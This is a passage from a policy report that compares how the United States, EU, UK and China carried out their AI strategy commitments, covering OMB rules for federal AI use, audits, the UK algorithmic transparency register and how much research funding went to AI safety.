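Safety tasks were evidently harder to confirm than others, though a few examples cannot prove that they were less complete. Research funding leads to public launches and involves partners who want publicity, while safety work often produces documents that agencies have good reason to keep private, such as a list of weaknesses in the power grid. Stanford HAI accepted that reason for infrastructure and for the companies' reports, but not for the transportation working group, whose existence there was little reason to keep secret.

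Neither count includes the order's most technical safety tasks. NIST's guidelines on safe development and the Energy Department's tools for testing weapons risks were due 270 days after the order. Stanford HAI's overview of its tracking project, *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, lists no update between day 180 and the order's revocation.

### Chief AI officers and compliance plans

Agencies finished some tasks on time, including OMB's guidance on government AI, memorandum M-24-10 of March 2024. OMB told each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a plan for complying with the memorandum. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) covers 266 agencies, using what they had made public by October 20, 2024.

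Of 35 large agencies (the 24 under the Chief Financial Officers Act, which include the main departments, and 11 others), 94% had publicly named a chief AI officer and 86% had published a compliance plan or a statement about their AI use. The white paper compares that 86% with the 12% of agencies that published AI plans under the 2019 order. This comparison overstates a real improvement, because the 86% excludes smaller agencies. Across all 266 agencies, only 80 had publicly named an officer and 55 had published a plan or statement.

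Of the chief AI officers whose names were public, 89% already had another main job, such as chief information officer, and only one came from outside government. About two-thirds of agencies did not specifically request money for AI in their 2025 budget proposals. Those that did, excluding the Defense Department, requested an average of $270,000 to run the chief AI officer's office. The Defense Department requested $435 million for its chief digital and AI officer.

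An appointment or a finished plan is good evidence that an agency carried out an instruction, but poor evidence that anyone is safer. For that, the appointed officer needs the time and authority to make program staff test their systems, the tests have to catch real faults, and somebody has to fix those faults or switch the system off. Of the 42 agencies that filed compliance plans, 37 mentioned an internal body to govern AI and 25 said they were writing guidance on generative AI, but only 14 specified safeguards for generative AI and 9 explained how those safeguards worked.

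Even those nine described a safeguard rather than its results. Better evidence would be a system's error rate before and after a change, the number of decisions reversed on appeal, or a list of systems that failed a test and were not deployed. Implementation trackers do not cover any of this because the orders seldom required it.

### How the rules for government AI changed

The same memorandum, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), required agencies to apply its minimum practices to safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI by December 1, 2024, or stop using it. Its replacement, M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), merges the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI.

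The structure survived, which is easy to miss in a text that opens with "global AI dominance" and complaints about bureaucracy. M-25-21 has seven minimum practices:

- testing before deployment
- an impact assessment
- monitoring for harm after deployment
- training for the staff who operate the system
- human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
- human review and appeal for people affected by a decision
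- a way for users and the public to give feedback

Agencies must still stop using a system that does not comply. The changes are in who decides, how soon, and what agencies owe the people affected.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |
| Extra time | Up to one year, with OMB's approval | No provision |
| Who can rule that a listed use is exempt | Only the chief AI officer, after a documented risk assessment | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
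| Pilot projects | Covered if used in real conditions | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |
| People affected by a decision | Notice of adverse decisions, an opt-out where practicable, and appeal | Appeal "when appropriate" |

The impact assessment changed too. In 2024 OMB asked agencies to record who would be most affected and how the system might fail, with special attention to "underserved communities". It also told them not to use AI unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks. In 2025 OMB kept the questions about privacy, civil rights and unlawful discrimination, but dropped the balancing test and the reference to underserved communities. It added an estimate of costs and savings, and a signature from whoever accepts the risk. The signature seems useful because investigators can see who accepted the risk if something goes wrong.

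The waiver rules in the two memoranda are almost identical. A chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system after finding, in writing, that compliance would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is unrelated to safety, and an agency under pressure could interpret it broadly. However, the officer cannot delegate the decision and must report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary as far as the law allows. Both memoranda exempt intelligence agencies from the minimum practices.

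The deadline moved 16 months later and the exemptions grew, so the commitment counts as diluted, not dropped, under this report's definitions. As written, it is still among the more demanding requirements that any of the four governments has imposed on itself.

### What happened at the 2026 deadline

Agencies' 2025 inventories list about 3,600 AI uses, up from roughly 2,133 the year before, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. Agencies classed 445 of these as high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs (Government Executive, 2026). That is 12% of the total, compared with about 16% for the two older categories in 2024, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

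Roughly half of the drop in the share comes from NASA, which went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it started listing research projects. Without NASA, the 2025 share is about 14%. Some of the drop may also come from agencies relabeling risky systems to escape the rules. Agencies ruled that 110 uses did not qualify as high-impact even though they were on OMB's list of presumed high-impact purposes.

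Many agencies justified those rulings by arguing that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution researcher, told FedScoop that this definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, called it confusing and a possible loophole, because high-impact systems usually inform a human instead of deciding alone. Both are right about the weakness, but it predates 2025, since OMB had already told agencies to apply a "principal basis" test in M-24-10. In 2025 it became easier for an official to rule a system out.

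Shortly after the April 2026 deadline, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Labor Department said it had put every required practice in place and had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. Its inventory lists one high-impact use, a tool for removing personal information. Veterans Affairs published more information, filling in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact systems, some of which help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four other systems or moved them back to a stage before deployment, where the rules do not yet apply.

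Other claims did not match agency records. NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory listed the monitoring arrangements as unfinished and the independent review as incomplete. The State Department had retired one high-impact system and met some requirements for the other two, but recorded no appeal process for either.

The Energy Department reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. Those decisions may well be correct, since the high-impact label seems a poor fit for a general office assistant. But outsiders can't tell from the inventory whether an agency corrected a mistake or evaded the requirements for high-impact uses, because the entry is the same in both cases.

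The largest gap is in law enforcement. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security had posted no updated inventories and did not respond to FedScoop. Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services did not respond either. Homeland Security agents use a high-impact app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and identify them by matching their faces against a database. Before the deadline, MeriTalk reported that none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment. A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's operations for more than 50 days, though agencies had a year's notice of the deadline and two years to get used to similar rules.

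These departments might have finished the work without posting it, so their compliance is unverifiable. That is a concern because the systems involved can contribute to someone's arrest.

Waivers mattered less than expected because agencies could instead reclassify a system, return it to a pilot or leave the fields blank. The only waiver FedScoop describes is for a Los Alamos National Laboratory document-search tool that the Energy Department did not class as high-impact.

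### The AI Action Plan after one year

Trackers of the July 2025 AI Action Plan follow the same method. CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, listed who is responsible for each provision, who supports them and what type of action the provision calls for. The best source for a count of results is *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), from the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank. The report split the plan into 103 recommendations and checked the public record as of August 27, 2026.

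The Wilson Center found that agencies had completed a public administrative output for 7 tasks, partly implemented 54 and started work on 9. The other 33, almost a third of the total, could not be verified from public information. "Completed" is a low standard here, because it can mean a published guideline or a new program. The Wilson Center praises the plan's approach, so hostility to the plan is unlikely to explain why it listed 33 tasks as unverifiable.

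| Area | Done by August 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing AI models | Several published evaluations | Evidence that agencies use the findings |
| Biosecurity | A 2024 framework still applies to federally funded research | New enforcement, and a way to share information on suspicious customers |
| Security of AI data centers | First draft of a NIST document | A final version |
| Computing for researchers | Access for more than 600 teams | The proposed financial market for computing power |
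| Building data centers | Sites selected, first projects in a faster permit process | Completed data centers |
| Exporting American AI | 78 applications | Publicly named export packages |

Model testing is one of the plan's successes. CAISI, NIST's testing body, published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with Britain's AI Security Institute, a preliminary study of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. A series of evaluations is better evidence of success than a single report, because producing a series takes staff and a working method. However, all three models are Chinese, so this work also serves the contest with China that the plan is mainly about, and it shows little about how closely the government examines American models.

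Agencies did worse on biosecurity. The plan called for stronger checks on companies that make DNA to order, whose products could help someone build a dangerous pathogen. The Wilson Center found no government-wide replacement for the 2024 framework that included the enforcement the plan requested. It also found no new channel for DNA companies to warn each other about fraudulent or malicious customers, though it says some of the work may be secret. Its article does not mention the promised research program on interpretability, control and robustness.

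Safety tasks as a group did not clearly lag behind the others. The kind of action a task required was a better predictor of whether agencies carried it out. Agencies did well on tasks they could finish by publishing something themselves, such as an evaluation or a call for applications, and badly on those that needed construction, money from Congress or the agreement of companies and foreign governments. Among the safety tasks, DNA screening depends on private companies, while model testing mostly does not.

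Government purchasing shows the same gap between output and effect. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other agencies, set up new ways to purchase AI, and the Wilson Center counts this among the plan's clearest results. GAO found that four agencies, including GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, so they could be buying AI faster without getting better at choosing it.

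A tracker can also miss important safety decisions that nobody had assigned as tasks. In June 2026 the administration temporarily used export controls to limit foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced system, after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, judged that the White House's approach to security vulnerabilities had by then "veered from" the AI Action Plan.

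## Progress reviews in the European Union and the United Kingdom

European and British strategies contain fewer dated tasks than the American orders, so reviewers rely more on their own judgment or on what governments report about themselves. Independent auditors carried out one large review in the EU, and the European Commission paid for another. The UK government has reviewed its own plan, and Parliament and its auditors have examined some of the same topics.

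### The audit of the Coordinated Plans

The European Court of Auditors, which is independent of the Commission, examines the EU's spending. Its *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024) was the first audit of the Commission's efforts to build up AI in Europe. The auditors examined how the Commission coordinated the 2018 and 2021 plans, and the AI research it funded from 2014 to 2022. They read internal documents, surveyed the 27 national authorities in charge of AI policy (20 replied) and reviewed samples that included 10 completed research projects. They did not cover skills or the final text of the AI Act.

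Most of the audit is about investment, because the plans had no other performance targets. The targets were €20 billion of public and private money over 2018–2020, and €20 billion a year after that. Investment exceeded the first target, but the gap with the United States more than doubled over the same period. The Commission had neither documented why it chose these figures nor worked out what each member state should contribute.

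The auditors and the Commission disagree about how much the Commission itself spent on AI research. The auditors counted €1.4 billion in AI grants for 2021–2022, €0.6 billion below target. In its reply, the European Commission (2024) put the figure at more than €3 billion, well above target. The figures differ because the auditors searched the titles of funded projects for terms such as "machine learning", while the Commission counted AI across its calls for proposals. The auditors' method would have missed AI projects with other titles, and the Commission's included research in other fields that merely uses AI.

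The Commission and the member states had also agreed in 2018 to review progress every year, and they never did. The Commission wrote one internal report, in 2022, which the auditors called incomplete because it covered only some of the Commission's actions and nothing recommended to member states. But the auditors published its count of late actions, which can be added up by area:

| Part of the 2021 plan | Actions due in 2021–2022 | Late |
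|---|---|---|
| Data, computing and coordination | 8 | 4 |
| Research and bringing it to market | 5 | 3 |
| AI that "works for people", including skills and regulation | 9 | 2 |
| Priority sectors such as health and transport | 16 | 11 |
| All | 38 | 20 |

The part of the plan that contains regulation did best, which counts against the view that governments favour investment and neglect safety. The numbers are small, though, and the same part includes training and education. The Commission can also propose a law without waiting for anyone else, whereas many investment actions depended on funding programmes that the EU adopted late. One of the largest shortfalls was in facilities where companies can test AI products. The 2018 plan envisaged €1.5 billion of EU money for them, but by the time of the audit the Commission had committed about €111 million.

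### What the auditors could say about trustworthy AI

The auditors devoted only a few paragraphs to ethics and regulation. They checked three promises from the 2018 plan and one from the 2021 plan.

| Promise | What the auditors found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics guidelines written by experts | Published in April 2019, with more detail in July 2020 | Operationalized |
| Review of liability rules for AI products | Commission report in 2020, proposed law in 2022 | Operationalized as a review |
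| "Ethics by design" in calls for research proposals | No such rules before 2021; applicants now describe the ethics of their AI | Diluted |
| Strategy for enforcing existing law on AI together | Some joint investigations, but no strategy | Not carried out by the time of the audit |

The Commission withdrew the proposed liability law in 2025, although a revised directive on defective products does cover AI.

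The ethics guidelines were finished almost on time, but they bound neither the member states nor the Commission itself when it awarded EU funding. No institution was responsible for making sure people applied them consistently across the EU. The auditors therefore could not establish that the 2018 plan "had actually succeeded in promoting trustworthy AI". They had no target to check it against, such as a commitment that every funded project would complete the experts' checklist by 2021.

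The auditors had the same difficulty with a scheme that had invested about €394 million in young AI and blockchain companies by the end of 2022. The Commission wanted to support breakthrough and ethical AI, but fund managers did not have to describe a company's AI work when applying or report on its risks later. In a sample of 20 recipients, the auditors found substantial evidence of AI or blockchain innovation at only six. Nobody had assessed whether any of it was ethical, so that part of the commitment cannot be verified.

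All five of the auditors' recommendations concern investment, infrastructure, monitoring of spending or the commercial use of research. The auditors did not recommend that the Commission check whether its ethics guidelines work, so an independent auditor does not necessarily take more interest in safety than the government does. The AI Act has since replaced voluntary guidelines with binding duties for some systems, though lawmakers have postponed several of those duties.

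### The OECD's survey of member states

In *Council conclusions on the Special Report No. 08/2024* (2024), EU ministers in the Council of the EU agreed that AI research projects need measurable targets, but added that the indicators should not create extra burdens for member states or grant recipients. The Commission had meanwhile turned to the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, for a new monitoring system.

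The first large result was the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which covers the member states' part of the plan. It is less independent than the audit. The Commission funded it, according to *Tracking Europe's progress on AI*, an article on the OECD's website. The OECD designed the method with the Commission, sent a questionnaire to all 27 governments in 2024 and interviewed officials from 23 of them. It then asked the authorities to validate the notes on their own countries. The results are therefore mostly what governments said they had done, although the researchers queried inconsistencies.

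Twenty-four member states had a national AI strategy by December 2024, and 21 said they had considered the EU plan in theirs. Only 12 had a dedicated budget. Fewer than half had well-defined indicators of progress, and while more than half said they had evaluated their strategies, relatively few had published the results.

The number of strategies depends on the source. The auditors listed Bulgaria among four countries without a strategy in mid-2023, while the OECD counts a Bulgarian "concept" from 2020 as a strategy. The OECD lists Slovakia as still writing its strategy, but the auditors did not include it among the four.

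A few governments track their plans closely. Austria tracks 65 measures and reports that 55 are complete, Malta tracks 72 action points, and Spain sends its ministers an annual report. Germany, which has one of the largest AI budgets in the EU, leaves each ministry to monitor its own actions and has no overall indicators. The OECD concluded that collective progress is hard to assess because there are so few external evaluations and regular public reports, and it recommended common EU-wide indicators. The auditors had made a similar criticism 18 months earlier.

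The OECD's figures barely capture work on trustworthy AI. The 2021 plan has a section on making AI work for people and be "a force for good in society", which covers both skills and a regulatory framework for trust. The OECD counted 154 measures under this heading in 25 countries. They are digital literacy classes, teacher training, university courses, retraining for workers and schemes to attract researchers. None of the named categories covers testing systems, protecting rights or handling complaints, so a government could score well under this heading through education measures such as teaching children to program robots.

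This is reasonable because the EU was writing the trust rules itself and the OECD was asking what member states had done. Elsewhere, the report mentions relevant national work, such as Spain's AI supervision agency and its pilot to help the makers of 12 high-risk systems comply with the AI Act. But nobody has added up such measures, so the main progress review of the EU's plan cannot show whether member states did more or less for trustworthy AI after 2021.

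### The British promises of 2021

The governance chapter of the UK's National AI Strategy listed more specific deliverables than the EU plans did. In July 2022 ministers published an AI Action Plan, which was largely their own account of the strategy's first year.

| Governance promise in 2021 | What followed |
|---|---|
| A standard for algorithmic transparency in government | First version in November 2021 |
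| A roadmap for AI assurance, meaning independent checks on AI systems | Published in December 2021 |
| A hub to help British organizations shape technical standards | Launched in October 2022 |
| A white paper on AI regulation in early 2022 | Policy paper in July 2022, white paper in March 2023 |
| Cross-government work to assess long-term AI risks | Little public evidence before ministers set up a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023 |

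Ministers produced the first three items fairly quickly. They published the promised white paper about a year late, so that promise counts as diluted. As in the United States, officials did reasonably well on tasks they could complete by publishing something. The long-term risk work was the hardest to check because the strategy described a process but not what it would produce.

### The government's 2026 review

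The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 had 50 recommendations. A year later, the UK government reported in a progress update that it had "met" 38 of them. The update does not list the 38 or explain what counts as met, and it refers readers to a public dashboard for details.

Eight of the 50 fall under regulation, safety and assurance. One of these concerns copyright, and another the role of the Alan Turing Institute, the national AI research institute. The update has no clear progress to report on either. It has more to say about the other six:

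| Recommendation | Progress reported in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Support and grow the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute | £240 million, over 100 researchers, 30 frontier models tested |
| Fund regulators' AI skills | A £3.6 million AI Capability Fund and an £8.9 million Regulators' Pioneer Fund |
| Put safe AI innovation into guidance to regulators | Guidance issued |
| Work with regulators on sandboxes, where companies try products under supervision | Schemes for medical and financial AI, and a call for evidence on a wider one |
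| Have regulators report each year on how they enable innovation | Still to start |
| Support AI assurance | A roadmap, a new measurement centre and an £11 million fund, not yet open to applications |

The institute's funding and testing are solid evidence that work was done. The update omits the promised consultation on legislation and the institute's statutory footing. If the dashboard marks the recommendation as met, it combines a commitment ministers had kept with one they had not.

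Regulators appear to have little money for AI work. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee judged that £10 million for regulators' AI work was insufficient. The two funds in the update total £12.5 million, and it is unclear how much of that is new. The update also directs regulators' capacity mainly towards supporting AI adoption, and ministers still have not asked regulators for a separate report on safety.

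None of the main parliamentary reviews checks the figure of 38, since they came out earlier and covered different questions. The National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament, surveyed 87 public bodies for a report published in March 2024. It found that 37% had deployed AI, and it wanted clearer accountability for the government's plans to adopt more. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee warned that old computer systems, poor data and a shortage of skills were holding AI back, and that slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk. Both reviews mainly examined whether the government could use AI well. They give some reason to doubt a confident official account of progress, but they do not show which of the 38 claims, if any, are wrong.

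### The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard

Outsiders can follow the transparency standard more easily than any other British commitment, because each completed task produces a public record. A department that uses an algorithmic tool fills in a two-part template. The Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* explains that the first part is a plain-language summary for the public and the second gives experts the details.

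The standard began as a voluntary scheme. A 2022 pilot produced six records from central government, police forces and regulators, according to OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of innovations in government. In February 2024 ministers announced that the standard would be mandatory for government departments. The policy on which tools need a record and which are exempt was last updated in December 2024.

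| Date | Published records |
|---|---|
| After the 2022 pilots | 6 |
| November 2024 | 9 |
| January 2025 | 33 |
| Latest count, after the end of 2025 | 125 |

Making the standard mandatory had almost no visible effect in the first nine months after the announcement. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the change. The figure of 33 comes from the Public Accounts Committee, whose members cited it as evidence that the government was moving too slowly.

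The government then set a more precise target of publishing a record, by the end of 2025, for every in-scope tool that departments had identified as of March 2025. It met that target, and the number of published records has almost quadrupled since January 2025. The commitment is therefore operationalized, about four years after the first version of the standard. The general rule achieved little until the government had a list of tools and a deadline, though criticism from MPs and journalists probably helped too.

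The target excluded public bodies attached to departments and any tool that a department started using after March 2025. Departments identified the tools themselves, so an unreported tool would not count as missing. Local councils, police forces and most of the health service are outside the mandatory scheme, and departments can withhold sensitive information. The requirement is government policy rather than a statute, and a department that ignores it faces no fine.

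This makes the British total of 125 records hard to interpret. American agencies listed about 3,600 AI uses in their 2025 inventories, but those include many internal and experimental systems that would not need a British record. The smaller British total could reflect narrower rules, less use of AI or incomplete reporting. Finding out which would require searching departments' contracts and spending for tools without a record. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Arriagada and Garrido, 2024) used the standard as one of three case studies of public registers, but it was written with help from people who work on the standard, so it is not that kind of audit.

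Even a complete register would show only what departments had disclosed about their tools, which nobody outside may have checked.

### How far to trust a government's review of itself

Some evidence suggests that governments overstate their progress when they assess themselves. Stanford's researchers could not fully confirm the White House's claims about the 2023 order. The European Commission presented the adoption of 23 national strategies as proof that its 2018 plan had succeeded. The auditors pointed out that only 10 countries had met the deadline, and that five of those had published their strategies before the plan existed.

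The worst figure in the EU evidence, 20 late actions out of 38, came from the Commission's own staff. Officials often know best which tasks are behind schedule, and they can be frank in an internal review because they don't expect it to be published. The auditors obtained that review, pointed out what it had left out and published the result. The British update, by contrast, is a public document with forewords by the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. It highlights what has gone well and contains little about the 12 unmet recommendations.

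Independent auditors also have limits. They are slow, and much of the EU audit's evidence was at least a year old when the audit was published. They also need something to measure a promise against. They had a count for the British register and at least a sum of money for European research grants. They had neither for "trustworthy AI", so more independence would not have helped them assess it.

### China's missing audit

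No one seems to have published an independent, task-by-task audit of China's 2017 plan or its 2025 successor. Officials may well have a detailed record of finished tasks from the yearly assessments that the State Council ordered. China has a national audit office, but it is part of the State Council, which wrote both plans.

Without such an audit, outsiders can see the laws, standards and ethics rules that Chinese authorities have published, but not the full list of tasks that officials drew up from the 2017 plan, which units were responsible for them, or which deadlines were missed. This matters most for promises that need not produce a public document, such as building a platform for security certification or supervising algorithms from design to results. Outsiders also cannot calculate a completion rate to compare with the American and British ones.

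## Safety and ethics in research funding calls

Nobody has audited China's AI plans task by task, but Chinese research funders publish what they will fund, how many grants they expect to award and how large each will be. American, British and European funders publish similar information.

### How a priority becomes a project

After a strategy names a research priority, a ministry or funder sets up a program with a budget and issues a call, usually divided into research directions. Scientists propose projects, reviewers score them, and those who win funding decide much of what they study.

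Funders can include safety in a call as a separate theme with its own budget, as a criterion that reviewers score, or through a research ethics form that applicants fill in. Only a separate theme lets outsiders see how much money is set aside for safety, but it is also the easiest of the three to cancel.

A safety aim can also be prominent in a call's objectives but less so in the research it invites. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which funds basic research, has a program on "explainable and generalizable" AI. NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) begins its scientific objectives with two standard safety subjects, the "poor robustness" and "poor explainability" of deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. The 17 research directions that follow include virtual cells, rare diseases, structural metals and proteins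 that tolerate extreme heat. Only one uses the word "robustness", to describe the grids used in physical simulations. Explainability comes up more often, mostly as a means to better chemistry, diagnoses or materials.

NSFC planned about 15 grants of RMB 400,000, 6 of RMB 3 million and 3 of RMB 8–12 million, for a total of RMB 48–60 million ($7–8 million). None of the research directions is mainly about safety. A few might help safety indirectly, such as theoretical work on why large models suddenly acquire new abilities. The selection rules favor original research, new AI methods and applications in science, and do not mention safety.

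NSFC never described this as a safety program, so it did not break a promise. Scientists have reasons other than safety to want explainable models. But anyone who classified the program by its title or opening paragraph would count all of it as safety research. NSFC's 2026 guide to the program lists the same objectives.

### What counts as safety research

*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI, sorts safety research into usable categories. Alignment covers research on controlling what AI systems tend to do, and robustness covers research on keeping them working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. Monitoring covers interpretability and evaluations for dangerous abilities. Systemic safety covers wider problems such as deepfakes and the misuse of AI in chemistry. Concordia AI leaves out the protection of model weights and data from theft,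 which it treats as security.

Safety research needs to be distinguished from research on social ethics and on content control. Social ethics research covers who gains and who loses from AI, and whether it treats people fairly. Content control research is about stopping a model from producing forbidden text, which in China includes political text. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), a Chinese standard requires developers to test generative AI with at least 2,000 questions and puts the political security of the regime first. A Chinese grant for "value alignment" could therefore fund research on models that deceive their users, or on better ways to make models refuse questions about politics.

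Funding categories cannot always neatly separate work on ordinary harmlessness from work on Chinese values, because some projects do both. Concordia AI describes one example, FLAMES, a set of test questions from the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab that covers harmlessness as well as Chinese values such as harmony.

Safety research is also hard to separate from ordinary AI research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) points out that legitimate safety research can also make models more capable. Work on instruction-following, for instance, makes a model easier to control and to sell.

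### Safety's share in three Chinese calls

NSFC has explicitly offered some funding for alignment research. Its call *Basic Research on Generative AI*, which took applications in January 2024, has six directions. One covers aligning large models with human values and safety, using methods that generalize well and withstand attack. Another covers automatic evaluation, including whether a model's output is accurate, useful and harmless. The other four, as listed in a notice from Hong Kong Baptist University, cover how abilities emerge, new architectures, efficient training, and models for particular industries.

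The sums were tiny. NSFC planned six grants of RMB 500,000 (about $70,000), each lasting one year.

Safety's share here means the money for calls chiefly about safety divided by the money for all AI calls from the same funder in the same period. That share is zero, because the generative AI call as a whole is not chiefly about safety. The calculation below instead treats each direction as a separate small call, which is more informative. It covers three NSFC calls whose projects were due to start between January and March 2024. The award numbers come from the generative AI call, NSFC's 2023 guide to the explainable AI program, and a Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (2023) staff notice about research on large models in business management.

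| Call | Planned grants | Total, using midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable and generalizable AI | 25–30 of RMB 0.8 million; 6–8 of RMB 3 million | RMB 43 million |
| Large models in business management | About 4 of RMB 2 million | RMB 8 million |
| Basic research on generative AI | 6 of RMB 0.5 million | RMB 3 million |
| All three | | RMB 54 million |

If NSFC awarded one grant in each of the six generative AI directions, which it did not promise to do, alignment received RMB 0.5 million. The share of funding that went to safety then depends almost entirely on what else is counted as safety research.

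| What counts as safety | Amount | Share of RMB 54 million |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | RMB 0.5 million | 0.9% |
| Alignment and evaluation | RMB 1 million | 1.9% |
| Also the whole explainable AI program, as "trustworthy AI" | RMB 44 million | 81% |

The share of this money that went to trustworthy AI was much closer to 0.9% than to four-fifths, though an official could claim the higher share using only real figures. The 0.9% slightly understates NSFC's support because the alignment grant lasted one year and most of the others lasted three or four. For 2024 alone, the alignment grant's share was nearly 3%, but the call included no money for a second year.

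In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other prominent researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. NSFC's three calls fall far short of that share unless the explainable AI program counts as safety or ethics research.

The three calls are also only part of NSFC's AI funding, much of which goes through general competitions where scientists choose their own subjects. NSFC's main research fund has a 2026 budget of RMB 41.86 billion, according to China's state broadcaster, CGTN (2026). Some of that money surely pays for safety research that no call covered.

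Later calls do not suggest a change of priorities. In its 2024 guide to research on generative AI in business management, NSFC offered about five grants of RMB 2 million each, on topics including product development and personalized marketing. Each is worth four times the alignment grant. According to *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (University of Marburg, 2026), many projects under a recent NSFC call apply generative AI to fields such as fusion energy and biomanufacturing.

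### The science ministry's program and the provinces

The 2017 plan also promised a national AI megaproject, which now issues its own funding calls. The program office's guide to the first open projects of 2026 still lists the plan's promise of a fairly complete set of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms among its overall goals. This goal is a poor fit for a research program because scientists cannot pass laws, though they could study what the laws should require.

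The guide has four research directions and six tasks, each lasting two years. The first task is to build AI agents that generate scientific hypotheses, design experiments and analyze the results. The guide requires these agents to operate safely within a larger system, and lists this alongside automatic scheduling and coordination. The conditions that apply to every task cover open source, use of the results in China and integration with the rest of the program. The office could easily have added a safety test to these conditions. NYU Shanghai (2026) published an English notice of the call in June.

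Chinese provinces have their own science foundations. In its 2026 guide to major projects, the Zhejiang Provincial Natural Science Foundation lists eight directions under artificial intelligence, with two grants planned for each. They include resilient software, robot hands and the deployment of large models across different chips, but none is about AI safety. Calls from other provinces, or for other types of project in Zhejiang, may cover it.

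### Estimates of Chinese safety funding

There appears to be no reliable estimate of how much the Chinese government spends on AI safety research. In 2024 Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news outlet, reported Concordia AI's view that the Chinese state had not yet made a major investment in this research. The article mentions a new grant program "for generative AI safety and evaluation" as a possible sign of change. This seems to be the six-grant call discussed above, in which only two of the research directions fit that description.

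Concordia AI counted an average of nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in the six months to May 2024. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports its latest count as 57 in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. Concordia AI also identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. Since the dedicated calls are so small, most of the funding for this work probably comes from general grants, university salaries, state-backed laboratories and companies, but the paper counts don't measure how much comes from each.

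Researchers outside those institutions have much less. In the newsletter ChinaTalk in October 2026, Nick Corvino described independent safety researchers in China as having "basically no money". Charitable funding for AI safety is also hard to measure. EconoTimes cites an estimate that scientific research received RMB 14.6 billion in donations in 2023, without any breakdown for AI safety.

A proper estimate would start with a list of individual grants. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, a US research center that advises the White House, tried this for Chinese AI research as a whole, classifying public awards with a rule based on the US government's definition of AI research. It found about 1% of NSFC's funds went to AI. For China's national research programs, it examined about 50% more total spending than CSET had but counted substantially less of it as AI, mainly because of its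 classification rule. Since two careful teams disagreed this much about what counts as AI, an estimate of AI safety funding would be even less reliable.

The data have also become harder to get. Stanford SCCEI's *A Handful of Elite Universities Have Dominated China's Basic Science Funding* uses records of 746,732 NSFC projects. The records up to 2019 came from NSFC's public database, but those for 2020–2023, when safety research on large models began, had to come from a commercial source.

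### The American program and its missing successor

The American record is easier to interpret because the US National Science Foundation (NSF) has run a call that was chiefly about safety. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) had proposal deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. The planned total was $20 million, according to the grants database Granted AI. In the first year, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, one of them at the GRASP Lab, the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory.

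Part of that money came from a private foundation, Open Philanthropy, which recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program. If the planned $20 million included that grant, the public share was $15 million over two years. NSF has put its total AI spending at more than $700 million a year, so even with the private money, the first year's awards equaled less than 1.6% of that total. This figure covers only the dedicated call, and other NSF programs also fund some safety research.

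A search for the right words in program titles would give a much larger figure.

| NSF program | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, first year | $10.9 million | Safety of AI and other systems that learn |
| Safety, Security, and Privacy of Open-Source Ecosystems, first awards | Up to $12 million | Vulnerabilities in open-source software |
| Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, one set of awards | $25.4 million | Cybersecurity and privacy |

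NSF gave eight teams up to $1.5 million each for the open-source work and announced the $25.4 million as part of one of its largest research programs. Secure software matters to anyone who runs an AI system, but counting both sums as spending on safe AI would more than quadruple the apparent total without adding any projects on how an AI model behaves.

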